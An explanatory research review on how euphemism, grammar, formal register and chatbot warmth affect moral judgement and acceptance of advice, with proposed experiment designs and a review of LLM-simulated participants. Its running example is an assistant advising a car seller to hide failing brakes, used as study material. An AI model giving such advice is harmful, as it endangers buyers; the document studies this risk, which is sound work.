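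*Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports that participants in the first two studies also rated how true and how deceptive the statements were, and those in the third rated the speaker. Participants considered both kinds of description largely honest and the speakers much more moral and trustworthy than liars. This matters for advice because readers who catch a lie can discount whatever else the liar says, but a mild word gives them no false statement to catch. However, the speakers were strangers with no known interest in the matter, and Alexander Walker pointed out that this is often not the case in real life.

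People can take offence at slanted words when the slant goes against them. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, reports eight experiments with 4,828 people, some of which used political phrases such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security". Partisans thought a speaker more trustworthy for using their own side's phrases and less trustworthy for using the other side's. A seller who wants to keep quiet about his brakes is therefore unlikely to object to wording that makes silence sound respectable.

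In the fourth study of the 2021 paper, the choice of term mattered less to participants who also read the facts of the event, although it still had some influence. Mild wording apparently has more effect when readers have to guess what happened.

Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'*, tested larger changes of wording on 680 people in France. Half read about six unethical company practices and half about six ethical ones, described in either plain or euphemistic terms. They rated each practice from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition about it. The table gives the results for the unethical practices, with the wording translated into English. Each group had 170 people.

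| Plain wording | Euphemistic wording | Rating, plain | Rating, euphemistic | Would sign against, plain | Would sign against, euphemistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "polluted the river" | "discharged effluents in the river" | 1.18 | 1.08 | 84% | 84% |
| "spread sewage sludge" on farmland | "spread biosolids" | 2.35 | 3.18 | 48% | 35% |
| "fired several employees" | "invited several collaborators to continue their career in more promising sectors" | 3.52 | 4.71 | 11% | 6% |
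| paid a "bribe" | paid a "soft commission" | 1.56 | 2.00 | 53% | 50% |
| used a supplier that "employs young children" | used one that "hires young employees under the legal working age" | 1.18 | 1.76 | 80% | 65% |
| used "strategic moral harassment" to make staff resign | "had to highly increase several professional constraints", after which staff left voluntarily | 1.11 | 3.00 | 81% | 28% |

The euphemism made judgements more lenient in five cases out of six. But only the dismissals were rated above the middle of the scale, and people had not thought very badly of those to begin with. People still considered a "soft commission" seriously wrong, and about as many would have signed a petition against it as against a bribe.

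The harassment case produced by far the largest effect, but it is the least informative about wording because its two versions give different facts. In the plain version, the company harassed people on purpose to avoid paying them compensation. The euphemistic version leaves out the purpose and the harassment, and "had to" suggests that the company had no choice. Readers therefore had good reason to judge that version less harshly.

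Farrow and colleagues also expected euphemisms to backfire among people who considered companies hypocritical, but those people responded to them much as everyone else did for all six unethical practices. However, the researchers asked about the hypocrisy of companies in general, and the descriptions did not come from the companies themselves. Someone who distrusts a particular speaker might still resist that speaker's euphemisms.

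In Stanley and Neck's *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024), a series of studies with 3,081 people, euphemistic labels made bribery and fraud seem less serious and made people less inclined to punish the wrongdoers. When the researchers explicitly restated the labels in plain terms, the effect shrank but did not disappear. An assistant that first calls a brake fault "a maintenance item" and then explains the danger might therefore leave a milder impression than one that states the danger first.

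Euphemisms can also fail. Farrow and colleagues cite Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues (2016), who showed in *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* that people viewed a person described as having "special needs" more negatively than one described as having a disability. A polite term can evidently pick up the associations it was meant to avoid.

### The candle toppled

A writer can keep the harsh noun and leave out the person responsible. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a story about a restaurant fire. In one version, Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and "ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled" and "the whole tablecloth ignited". The nouns, verbs and adjectives were the same in both.

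Students who read that Mrs Smith toppled the candle blamed her more than the other students did, with an average rating of 4.83 compared with 4.01 on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations, a medium effect. They also thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 compared with $689. In a further experiment, students first learned how much blame an independent panel had given her. The panel's verdict and the grammar both made a large difference to what they thought she should pay, and the difference due to grammar was $153.

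In one study, wording affected how much people blamed a man even when they had watched what he did. Fausey and Boroditsky asked 589 people about the 2004 Super Bowl show at which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some read that he "tore part of the bodice" and others that "part of the bodice tore". The first group gave him 39% of the blame on average, and the second gave him 30%. The gap was much the same among those who also watched the video.

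In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the restaurant experiments with a large sample of Americans and got the same results. With Croatian students reading in Croatian, they found a smaller effect on blame and no effect on how much money participants thought the person should pay. The effect in English seems real, but it may depend on how a language usually describes accidents.

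This doesn't necessarily apply to the passives of professional prose, which Fausey and Boroditsky expressly distinguish from sentences like "The candle toppled." That sentence suggests that nobody toppled the candle, while "the candle was toppled" implies that somebody did, without identifying them. The evidence on passives is weaker. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee examined over 22,000 posts on a site where people describe a conflict and others decide whether they were in the wrong. Posts that received different verdicts differed in their use of the first-person passive. But people who have behaved badly may tell their stories differently, so the grammar need not have influenced the verdict.

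Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, come closest to the subject of dangerous advice. In their study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional system whose home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In the active version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure; in the other, a recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 50 out of 100 in one version and 49 in the other. A more detailed analysis suggested that the active version increased blame of the AI among people with little experience of such systems. That result is fragile, and the students read a report about bad advice rather than the advice itself.

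Nominalizations such as "disclosure" are more typical of an assistant's prose than passives are, but none of these experiments tested them separately.

### Which part of the wording matters?

Researchers who compare a harsh term with a mild one cannot tell whether the mild term made people more lenient or the harsh one made them more severe. Five experiments by the psychologists Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski, described in Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019), help to separate these possibilities. Participants read the same description of the treatment of terrorism suspects under different headings. They objected more to the treatment when the heading and questions used the term "torture" than when the term was "enhanced interrogation".

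In the last experiment, with 1,223 people, Rios and Mischkowski added the labels "interrogation" and "harsh interrogation". Both produced reactions similar to those for "enhanced interrogation", so the official euphemism softened opinion no more than an ordinary word or even an openly unpleasant one. Reactions differed only for "torture", a word that condemns the act as well as naming it.

This result weakens the case against the professional register. Neither the blunt nor the professional reply about the brakes contains a condemning word such as "cheat" or "deceive". If such words account for most of the effect, those two replies should seem about equally wrong, and only the moralising reply should differ.

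Vagueness can also make an act seem more acceptable. The term "biosolids" had this effect, and Farrow and colleagues suggest the reason is that people are less likely to understand what it means. But technical vocabulary alone evidently does not make an act seem milder. People judged the discharge of "effluents", also a technical term, at least as harshly as pollution. They probably understood that a factory was putting waste into a river.

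A precise technical term tells an informed reader enough to work out the harm, while an evasive one leaves several possibilities open, including harmless ones. "The brake fluid is leaking and the car may not stop" is precise, whereas "the braking system requires attention" could mean a worn pad or brakes that are about to fail. Precision also depends on the reader, since a mechanic can see danger in a phrase that means nothing to the buyer. A writer can also be exact about one thing and evasive about another, as in the memo that Katz analysed, which was specific about the vehicles but called the people a load.

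Leaving out the victims may reduce sympathy for them, but the evidence on whether it changes opinions is limited and mostly concerns meat. The University of Oslo's *The meat paradox* says that the word "beef" creates a distance from the animal that "cow" does not. *Pork Or Pig?*, by Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates, mentions an earlier finding that people felt less empathy for cows when they read that someone had "harvested" them rather than "slaughtered" or "killed" them. But in two randomised trials that Faunalytics ran itself, calling meat "cow" or "pig" had no significant effect on how much of it people said they ate or on their agreement with statements in favour of animal welfare. A large effect on reported eating was unlikely, because people were reporting meals they had eaten before they saw the wording.

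Softening the word for an act seems to make it look only slightly less wrong. In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) had 38 people read 40 short scenarios, each in three versions that differed in a key word or phrase. One version used a direct term such as "to lie", one used a softer term such as "to conceal", and one described acceptable behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average severity rating was 4.09 for the direct terms, 3.61 for the softer ones and 0.74 for acceptable behaviour. The softer terms therefore closed only about a seventh of the gap between the ratings for direct terms and acceptable behaviour.

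The difference between the direct and softer terms was 0.48 points, and it was still 0.43 after the researchers controlled for how unpleasant and emotionally arousing the words were, and for their length and frequency. Something other than emotional colour must therefore explain most of the difference. Part of the explanation may be that the terms differ in meaning, since lying requires saying something false, while a person can conceal a fact by staying silent, which many people consider less wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking were no less affected by the softer terms than others, although a sample of 38 could easily be too small to show a difference.

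### The brakes, one change at a time

The table changes one thing at a time in the advice to the seller. The last column gives predictions based on these experiments, none of which involved cars or assistants.

| Advice to the seller | What changes from "Don't tell the buyer the brakes are failing" | Likely effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheat the buyer by keeping quiet about the failing brakes." | Condemns the act | Clearly harsher |
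| "Don't tell the buyer the braking system requires attention." | Hides the danger | More lenient |
| "Don't tell the buyer the brake fluid is leaking and the car may not stop." | States the danger more exactly, in technical terms | No more lenient, perhaps harsher |
| "The buyer should not be told the brakes are failing." | Leaves out whoever would tell him | Uncertain, perhaps slightly more lenient |
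| "Don't mention that the brakes are failing." | Leaves out the buyer | Little or none |

The original professional reply, "Disclosure of the failing brakes to the purchaser is not recommended", mentions both the danger and the buyer, and it is no less damning than the blunt reply. It mainly differs by leaving out the people who would act, and that change has the least certain effect. On this evidence, a professional register that still mentions the danger should make the advice seem only slightly less wrong, if at all.

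The risk is greater when a professional register leads to euphemisms. A writer who has already used "disclosure" and "purchaser" may think "failing brakes" looks out of place and replace it with a milder phrase. A company that wants its assistant to sound professional would therefore do better to check whether readers can still recognise the harm in a reply than to count its technical terms.

### Judging a stranger and deciding for oneself

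In nearly all these experiments, participants judged somebody else's behaviour and had nothing to gain from being lenient. But Bandura's theory is largely about how people excuse their own behaviour, and the car seller is deciding what he himself should do.

An exception is *The Effects of Euphemism Usage in Business Contexts* (2016), by Rittenburg, Gladney and Stephenson. According to Farrow and colleagues' summary, participants were more likely to call a business practice appropriate, and to say they would do it themselves, when they read a euphemistic description of it. This is the most direct support for the idea that mild wording could weaken moral objections. The study also shows why approval is a poor guide to conduct, since a manager overseeing the decision made no significant difference to people's attitude to the practice but did affect whether they said they would go through with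 it.

Mild wording could affect the seller more or less than it affected the participants in these experiments. He wants the money, so he may welcome a phrase that makes silence sound ordinary. But he has felt the pedal sink under his foot, and Walker and colleagues found that wording matters less to people who know the details. Someone who asks an assistant about a danger he has never seen does not have that knowledge to weigh against the wording.

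## How can the effect of tone be separated from the effect of content?

Much of the evidence on expert manner and mild wording is limited because the facts changed along with the wording. The witness with the powerless speaking style sounded less certain as well as less polished, and the euphemism for workplace harassment didn't mention the harassment. An experiment on register has to keep the advice fixed while changing its wording. It also has to include good advice, so that researchers can tell whether the register makes people worse at distinguishing good advice from bad or more willing to accept advice in general.

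### Four versions of each reply

The simplest suitable experiment varies two things at once. The register is either plain or professional and the guidance is either safe or unsafe, so every reply has four versions. The man with the failing brakes could get any of these:

| | Plain | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Tell the buyer the brakes are failing. | Disclosure of the failing brakes to the purchaser is recommended. |
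| Unsafe | Don't tell the buyer the brakes are failing. | Disclosure of the failing brakes to the purchaser is not recommended. |

Researchers would write a set like this for dozens of situations and randomly assign which version each participant reads. The participant then says whether the person should follow the advice. Because assignment is random, the groups reading the four versions should not differ systematically in anything else, such as how much they know about cars. Nobody should see the same situation twice, since someone who has read both wordings will guess what the study is about.

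If half the replies are dangerous, participants will soon become warier than ordinary users. Most replies should therefore be safe, although this leaves fewer judgements of unsafe ones. Unsafe advice also tends to be convenient, as staying silent is for the seller. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists "myside bias" among the reasons people believe falsehoods, along with poor discernment and a low threshold for acceptance. People may be similarly lenient towards advice that suits them, so the study should include some situations where the safe course is the convenient one.

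### Why the average effect can mislead

Suppose people accept 80% of safe advice and 40% of unsafe advice when the wording is plain. When the wording is professional, they accept 85% and 55%. Acceptance is then 5 percentage points higher for safe advice and 15 points higher for unsafe advice, an average of 10.

The average rise would be the same if acceptance had risen by 15 points for safe advice and 5 for unsafe advice, but the professional register would then have helped people tell the two apart. To distinguish these cases, researchers need the interaction, which is the difference between the two rises. Here it is 15 − 5 = 10 points, with the larger rise for unsafe advice, which should worry a safety researcher.

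The separate rises in acceptance of safe and unsafe replies still matter for estimating the expected harm. If 95 of every 100 replies were safe, switching to the professional register would lead people to accept about five more safe replies and fewer than one more unsafe one. That could be worthwhile for advice about stains but far too dangerous for advice about brakes.

### Discernment and leniency

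Signal detection theory offers a way to separate discernment from acceptance bias, which percentages do not fully do. It assumes that readers accept a piece of advice when its apparent soundness passes some threshold. Sound advice seems more sound on average, but some unsound advice seems just as sound.

Let H be the share of sound advice that people accept and F the share of unsound advice that they accept. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

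d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average impression made by sound advice and the average impression made by unsound advice. A value of 0 means that people cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 when people lean neither way and negative when they lean towards accepting.

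| | Plain | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| H (sound advice accepted) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| F (unsound advice accepted) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | 0.13 |
| d′ (discernment) | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| c (threshold) | −0.29 | −0.58 |

In this invented case, the professional register makes people somewhat less discerning and considerably more lenient. If only their threshold for accepting advice had moved, with d′ staying at 1.09, they would have accepted about 87% of the sound advice and 51% of the unsound. Those rises of 7 and 11 points would also have produced an interaction of about 4 points, without any loss of discernment. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that H minus F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, mixes discernment with leniency.

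The distinction affects how a company should respond to the result. Stanislaw and Todorov mention research in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changed how willing they were to convict but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. If register has a similar effect, a warning that makes users more cautious might offset it, though they would also reject some good advice. If register instead makes users worse at telling good advice from bad, they would need help judging the content.

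The formulas assume that impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which researchers cannot check from yes-or-no answers. They can check it if people rate the advice on a scale, but the difference between the average ratings for sound and unsound advice depends partly on how people use the scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, calculated that among people with identical discernment, the difference on a seven-point scale would be 0.997 if they used the whole scale and 2.180 if they gave mostly 1s and 7s. A confident professional reply might well push people towards the ends of the scale.

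Higham and colleagues recommend a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In the experiment on advice, this area would be the chance that a randomly chosen sound suggestion gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counting as half. In Higham and colleagues' calculations, the area varied by only 0.019 across three ways of using the scale. Researchers should choose the measure before they have the data, because the wrong one can create a false effect or hide a real one when acceptance bias differs between conditions, as Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018) note in a simulation study of interactions.

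Small samples of advice are a further difficulty, because someone who accepts all five sound suggestions has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number shown, which makes H 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

### How many people it takes

Interactions are expensive to study. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size (80% power) with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If each person makes one judgement, the number needed in each group is approximately:

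n = 7.85 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the groups) ÷ (effect)²

Here p is the share of people in a group who accept the advice. Detecting the invented interaction involves all four groups. The sum is 0.775 and the effect is 0.10, so n is about 610 per group, or about 2,440 people in total. Detecting only the 15-point rise for unsafe advice involves two groups and a larger effect, so n is about 170 per group, or about 340 people in total.

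Even that is not enough to establish a loss of discernment, which would take about 1,750 people per group by the same approach. The change in d′ is harder to detect than the interaction in percentages because leniency could produce part of the 10 points. Asking each person to judge many replies considerably reduces the number of participants needed. But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so 20 judgements from one person provide less information than one each from 20 people.

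With 170 people per group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting whether a professional register makes unsafe advice more acceptable, but a poor chance of detecting whether it has a larger effect on unsafe advice than on safe advice. A small study that finds no such interaction is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### Keeping the content the same

Rewriting a reply in another register easily changes what it says. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had a chatbot add polite phrases to answers. The polite false answers averaged 75 words, against 65 for the neutral ones. The sample prompt also asked for text "less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry", which is itself a change of register. One polite false answer, about who designed Hearst Castle, ended by suggesting further inquiry, a hint of doubt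 that the neutral answer lacked. The researchers then asked the chatbot which politeness markers it had used, but that question could not reveal other changes.

A better procedure starts from a fixed list of claims that every version must contain. Readers who don't know the purpose of the study then see one version each and write down what it recommends, what could go wrong, how likely that is and how sure the writer sounds. If the answers differ between registers, the researchers rewrite the reply or drop it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took some of these precautions in *Critical or Compliant?* when they varied how confident an AI system's explanations sounded. Their annotators checked the original explanations without knowing the experimental conditions, and the versions in different tones differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

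Researchers also need a manipulation check, which tests whether the wording had the intended effect on tone. A separate group rates how technical, warm, certain and readable each reply is. The professional replies should be rated more technical than the others but about as certain. People in the main experiment should not answer these questions before judging the advice, because being asked about tone would make them notice it.

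Some differences between the replies may need to stay. The professional reply may affect belief by making its writer seem more expert, so adjusting the replies until both writers seem equally expert could remove the effect under study. Readability is harder to handle because a professional register can raise or lower it. Researchers could vary layout and euphemism separately from register. For euphemism, they could add replies in both registers that call the failing brakes "a maintenance item."

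### One scenario is not enough

A result from the scenario about the car's brakes might not hold for other scenarios. The word "disclosure" may remind people of legal duties, for example, so that the professional reply makes staying silent look worse in this case and better in all others. Recruiting more participants would make the result for this scenario more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the result applies to others.

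Researchers should therefore treat the situations, like the people, as a sample from a larger population. This means drawing situations from a broad list of questions that users ask and using a statistical model that lets both the baseline and the effect of register vary between situations. The uncertainty in the result then reflects how much the results differ between situations. Park and colleagues used 400 scenarios, showed each of their 800 participants only one explanation and gave each scenario its own baseline in the analysis. This design prevents people from comparing tones, but it yields only one set of answers per person, so researchers cannot calculate d′ for individuals. They would have to pool answers from different people, and Stanislaw and Todorov advise doing so only when those people have similar discernment and bias.

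### From ratings to actions

Participants who call the seller's silence acceptable would not necessarily sell someone a dangerous car themselves. People's opinions can be only weakly related to their conduct. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) analyses data on 59,508 people from 62 countries, in which beliefs about climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with how much people did in a task that measured environmental action. Researchers should therefore measure perceived legitimacy, moral friction and compliance separately.

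| What it is meant to show | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived legitimacy | Rating of how sound the advice is | People may think advice would work and still think it wrong to follow |
| Perceived legitimacy | Rating of how acceptable the act is | Costs nothing, and people may give the respectable answer |
| Moral friction | Expected guilt | People may predict their feelings badly, and the question suggests that guilt is appropriate |
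| Moral friction | Delay before deciding | Dense wording takes longer to read |
| Moral friction | Checking another source | May reflect doubt about the facts rather than about right and wrong |
| Moral friction | Asking someone else | May be a search for permission |
| Compliance | Stated intention | People often don't do what they say they will |
| Compliance | A small choice that costs money | The stakes are far lower than in real danger |
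| Compliance | A harmless stand-in for the dangerous act | People may treat it as a game |

Researchers can partly remedy some of these weaknesses. They can put the advice on one screen and the decision on the next, so that less of the time on the second screen is spent reading. They can also offer two kinds of help, one about facts and one about what other people consider fair, and record which the participant opens.

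Researchers could measure compliance with a simulated car sale in a laboratory. One participant sells an imaginary car to another, knowing that it has a fault that will cost the buyer part of a cash bonus. An assistant recommends disclosure or silence in one of the two registers, and the researchers record what the seller tells the buyer. This measures an action that can harm another person, but someone who would cheat a stranger out of a dollar might never risk the stranger's life by hiding a brake fault, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real sales.

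No single measure is enough, but each has different weaknesses. If professional wording lowered expected guilt, reduced checking and led more sellers to keep quiet, reading speed or a wish to look respectable would be unlikely to explain all three effects. If it changed only the ratings, the evidence that it puts anyone in danger would be weak.

### Studying danger safely

An experiment on dangerous guidance must not put anyone in danger. The cash sale meets this requirement, and so do invented products. Participants could read that two fictional cleaning fluids must never be mixed and later receive advice about using them. Without the warning, they could not tell safe advice from unsafe, and d′ would be close to zero whatever the register. Because the fluids do not exist, participants who remember the unsafe advice could not hurt anybody with it.

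Informed consent is difficult because telling participants that the study is about tone would make them watch for tone, and telling them that some advice is dangerous would make them suspicious of all of it. Pak and colleagues obtained consent and told participants that they were testing the usability of a new chatbot. Telling participants that the assistant is experimental and can make mistakes is more honest and resembles the notices on real chatbots. Researchers should get an ethics board's approval for any information they withhold. Participants should be able to leave at any time without penalty, as in Park and colleagues' study, which also excluded scenarios with graphic violence or hate.

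In a debriefing afterwards, the researchers explain the real purpose and let people withdraw their answers. They also correct every piece of unsafe advice. Because repetition makes statements seem truer, the correction should state the right advice without repeating the wrong advice. In the car sale, the researchers should repay any buyer who lost money. The seller also needs care, since he may have just learned that he would cheat a stranger on a machine's advice. The debriefing can explain that the experiment was designed to encourage cheating.

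These precautions make the experiment less like ordinary use. Pak and colleagues told participants after each question whether they had answered correctly, which is considerate but teaches them that the assistant makes mistakes. Real users rarely get such quick feedback, so it is better to correct participants after all the measurements are complete.

### Could simulated users replace people?

Large language models might be a cheap substitute for human participants. Researchers give a model a description of a person, show it one version of the reply and ask how that person would respond. They can simulate thousands of participants this way in an afternoon, without exposing anyone to dangerous guidance. But the results are useful only if register affects the model's answers as it affects people's.

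This experiment needs to detect an interaction, which models reproduce less reliably than main effects. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three models. The models reproduced 73–81% of main effects but only 46–63% of interactions. When the original study had found no effect, they produced a significant one in 68–83% of cases, and they did worse on socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports a larger gap, with 84 of 111 main effects reproduced but only 6 of 22 interactions. Interactions often fail to replicate with people too, so some of the original findings may have been wrong.

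The result can also depend on which model is used. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) compared language models with 522 people who had rated the accuracy of news headlines, with or without a credibility label from an AI system. The labels had a tiny effect on people (partial eta squared of about 0.003). The effect was similar for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (0.002), but more than 50 times the human figure for a small Llama model (0.168). The human data were needed to tell which model's result to trust.

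Even a close match between model and human results may prove little. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects in survey experiments. Of these, 58 were close enough to the human result to pass a standard test, but for 42 of the 58, a prediction of no effect would also have passed. The other 16 are better evidence, since a model that ignored the treatments would be expected to get only one or two of this kind. They also tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on messages about what other people believe. The messages shifted the model's beliefs about social norms by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for people. Researchers therefore cannot simply scale down models' answers on the assumption that models exaggerate.

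Simulations are especially risky for predicting compliance. Li and Ji found that the correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among people but between 0.39 and 0.75 in simulated answers, depending on the prompt. Simulated people act on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do, so a simulation could wrongly suggest that a change in perceived legitimacy would change behaviour.

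Training on relevant data doesn't reliably help. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated two field trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination, in Ghana and Sweden. A cash payment in Sweden had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants they used for comparison. Four models trained on similar studies gave estimates of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training the models on a fifth of the trial's own participants made the estimates much steadier, but their errors were indistinguishable from those of a forecast that the treatments would have no effect.

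Simulated users can still help researchers prepare an experiment. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) consider them useful for exploring ideas and choosing between designs, but not for replacing people when testing a hypothesis. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated participants and examines their reasoning to check whether they understand a question as intended. The same approach could flag professional replies that seem to differ in meaning from their plain versions, before human readers make the final check.

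Hullman and colleagues also describe statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller set of human ones and corrects for the model's errors. When its assumptions hold, it gives an unbiased estimate with fewer people, but the reduction may be small. In the Swedish trial, Batistoni and colleagues' best gain was equivalent to adding 15% more participants, and a simple regression on four survey questions did almost as well. With a gain of that size, the experiment on register would still need about 2,100 real people.

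## Do people believe a chatbot more when only its tone changes?

Several research teams have given people the same chatbot answers in different tones. Tone often changed how readily people accepted an answer, but a neutral tone was not always the most persuasive. In some experiments people accepted more false information from a friendly chatbot than from a neutral one, so warmth may be a bigger risk than formality. The results are hard to compare because "neutral" meant something different in each experiment and the researchers rarely managed to change the tone alone.

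### Friendly answers and false claims

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger could treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational, even when it was blatantly wrong. Liao and Sundar think that people usually expect machines to lack human intuition, and that a conversational style weakens this expectation.

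Some participants could also click a button to verify the reply. A warning icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Only those who clicked the button became so. Nearly half of the participants who had the button used it, but they may have been the ones who already had doubts.

Every reply in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether the change in tone made people worse at telling true replies from false ones or simply more willing to believe any reply. McVerry also gives no effect sizes, so the difference could be slight.

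In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard trivia questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly, and participants could look anything up before choosing their own answers. A neutral version of the chatbot stated the facts and linked to sources. A warm version gave the same answer, rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", use emojis and emotional words, and end with an offer to explore the topic further.

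When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people would agree with it were about twice as high for the warm version, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.030, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if warmth had no effect). Yazan and colleagues present this as evidence that warmth encourages overreliance. The odds of agreeing were also about 1.9 times as high for the warm version when the chatbot was right, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more inclined to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It had no significant effect on how many questions people got right.

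Warmth also did not seem to work by discouraging people from checking. A browser extension recorded which pages participants visited, and warmth made no significant difference to whether they looked elsewhere. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to look.

Earlier research on warmth is mixed, according to Yazan and colleagues' summary. Anderl et al. (2024) found that people thought information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation. An encyclopaedia entry is closer to a professional register than a chat is, so this result counts against the idea that a professional register is more persuasive. Takayanagi et al. (2025) found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial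 adviser more, although its guidance was worse. Xiao et al. (2024) found that people were no more accepting of warm chatbots but saw less risk in using them. That could matter for dangerous guidance, because people who see less risk have less reason to hesitate.

*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a student experiment, found no overall effect of tone. The 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas, then reconsidered after advice from a chatbot that was neutral, expressed care, or talked as if it and the user faced the problem together. People moved towards its advice to a similar extent in all three cases, but they barely noticed the difference in tone, so this was a weak test. In an exploratory analysis, those who had been unsure of their own judgement followed the caring chatbot more than the neutral one, but this result needs confirming.

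### When a plain voice persuades more

Warmth can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and answered both questions again.

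The assistant used the same counterarguments with every participant. The plain version answered each question in a sentence, gave three bullet points and encouraged the participant to re-evaluate the budget. The warm version added praise and emojis. Some participants also got explanations and analogies tailored to their job, studies or hobbies.

The plain, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or tailoring alone reduced the assistant's effect by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which could be an advantage when people want an accurate answer about flood risk. Praise and tailoring may also have looked like attempts to persuade. Participants rated the plain assistant slightly higher for competence-based trust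 (5.09 out of 7, against 4.79 to 4.87 for the others), but the differences were not significant.

The answers' length and readability may also explain the result. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words contained no information about the budget. Warmth and tailoring both made the answers easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues took length and readability into account, neither warmth nor tailoring had a significant effect by itself, although the combination still mattered. Length and readability changed along with the tone, so the analysis could not separate their effects from the effect of tone.

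People's decisions did not follow their opinions. Of those who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, and tone made no detectable difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that tone may have moved people's confidence too little to change a yes-or-no decision. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so it can't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. The budget decision also had no right answer, so participants who were influenced by the assistant were not necessarily making a mistake.

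Pak and colleagues did use right and wrong answers, and they too found that people accepted more from a neutral chatbot than from a polite one. They gave a quiz of 30 hard questions to 196 students from a public university and a military academy. 76 students had no help, 68 used a neutral chatbot and 52 used a polite one, which added phrases such as "with respect". The chatbot was wrong on nine questions. Students without help got 39% right, compared with 68% for the neutral group and 69% for the polite group.

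Students accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.25 from the neutral chatbot and 0.20 from the polite one. These rates appear to be shares of all 30 questions, because students could hardly have reached their quiz scores otherwise. If so, they accepted about 7.5 of the nine wrong answers from the neutral chatbot and 6 from the polite one. They accepted nearly all of the 21 right answers from both, about 19.2 from the neutral chatbot and 18.6 from the polite one.

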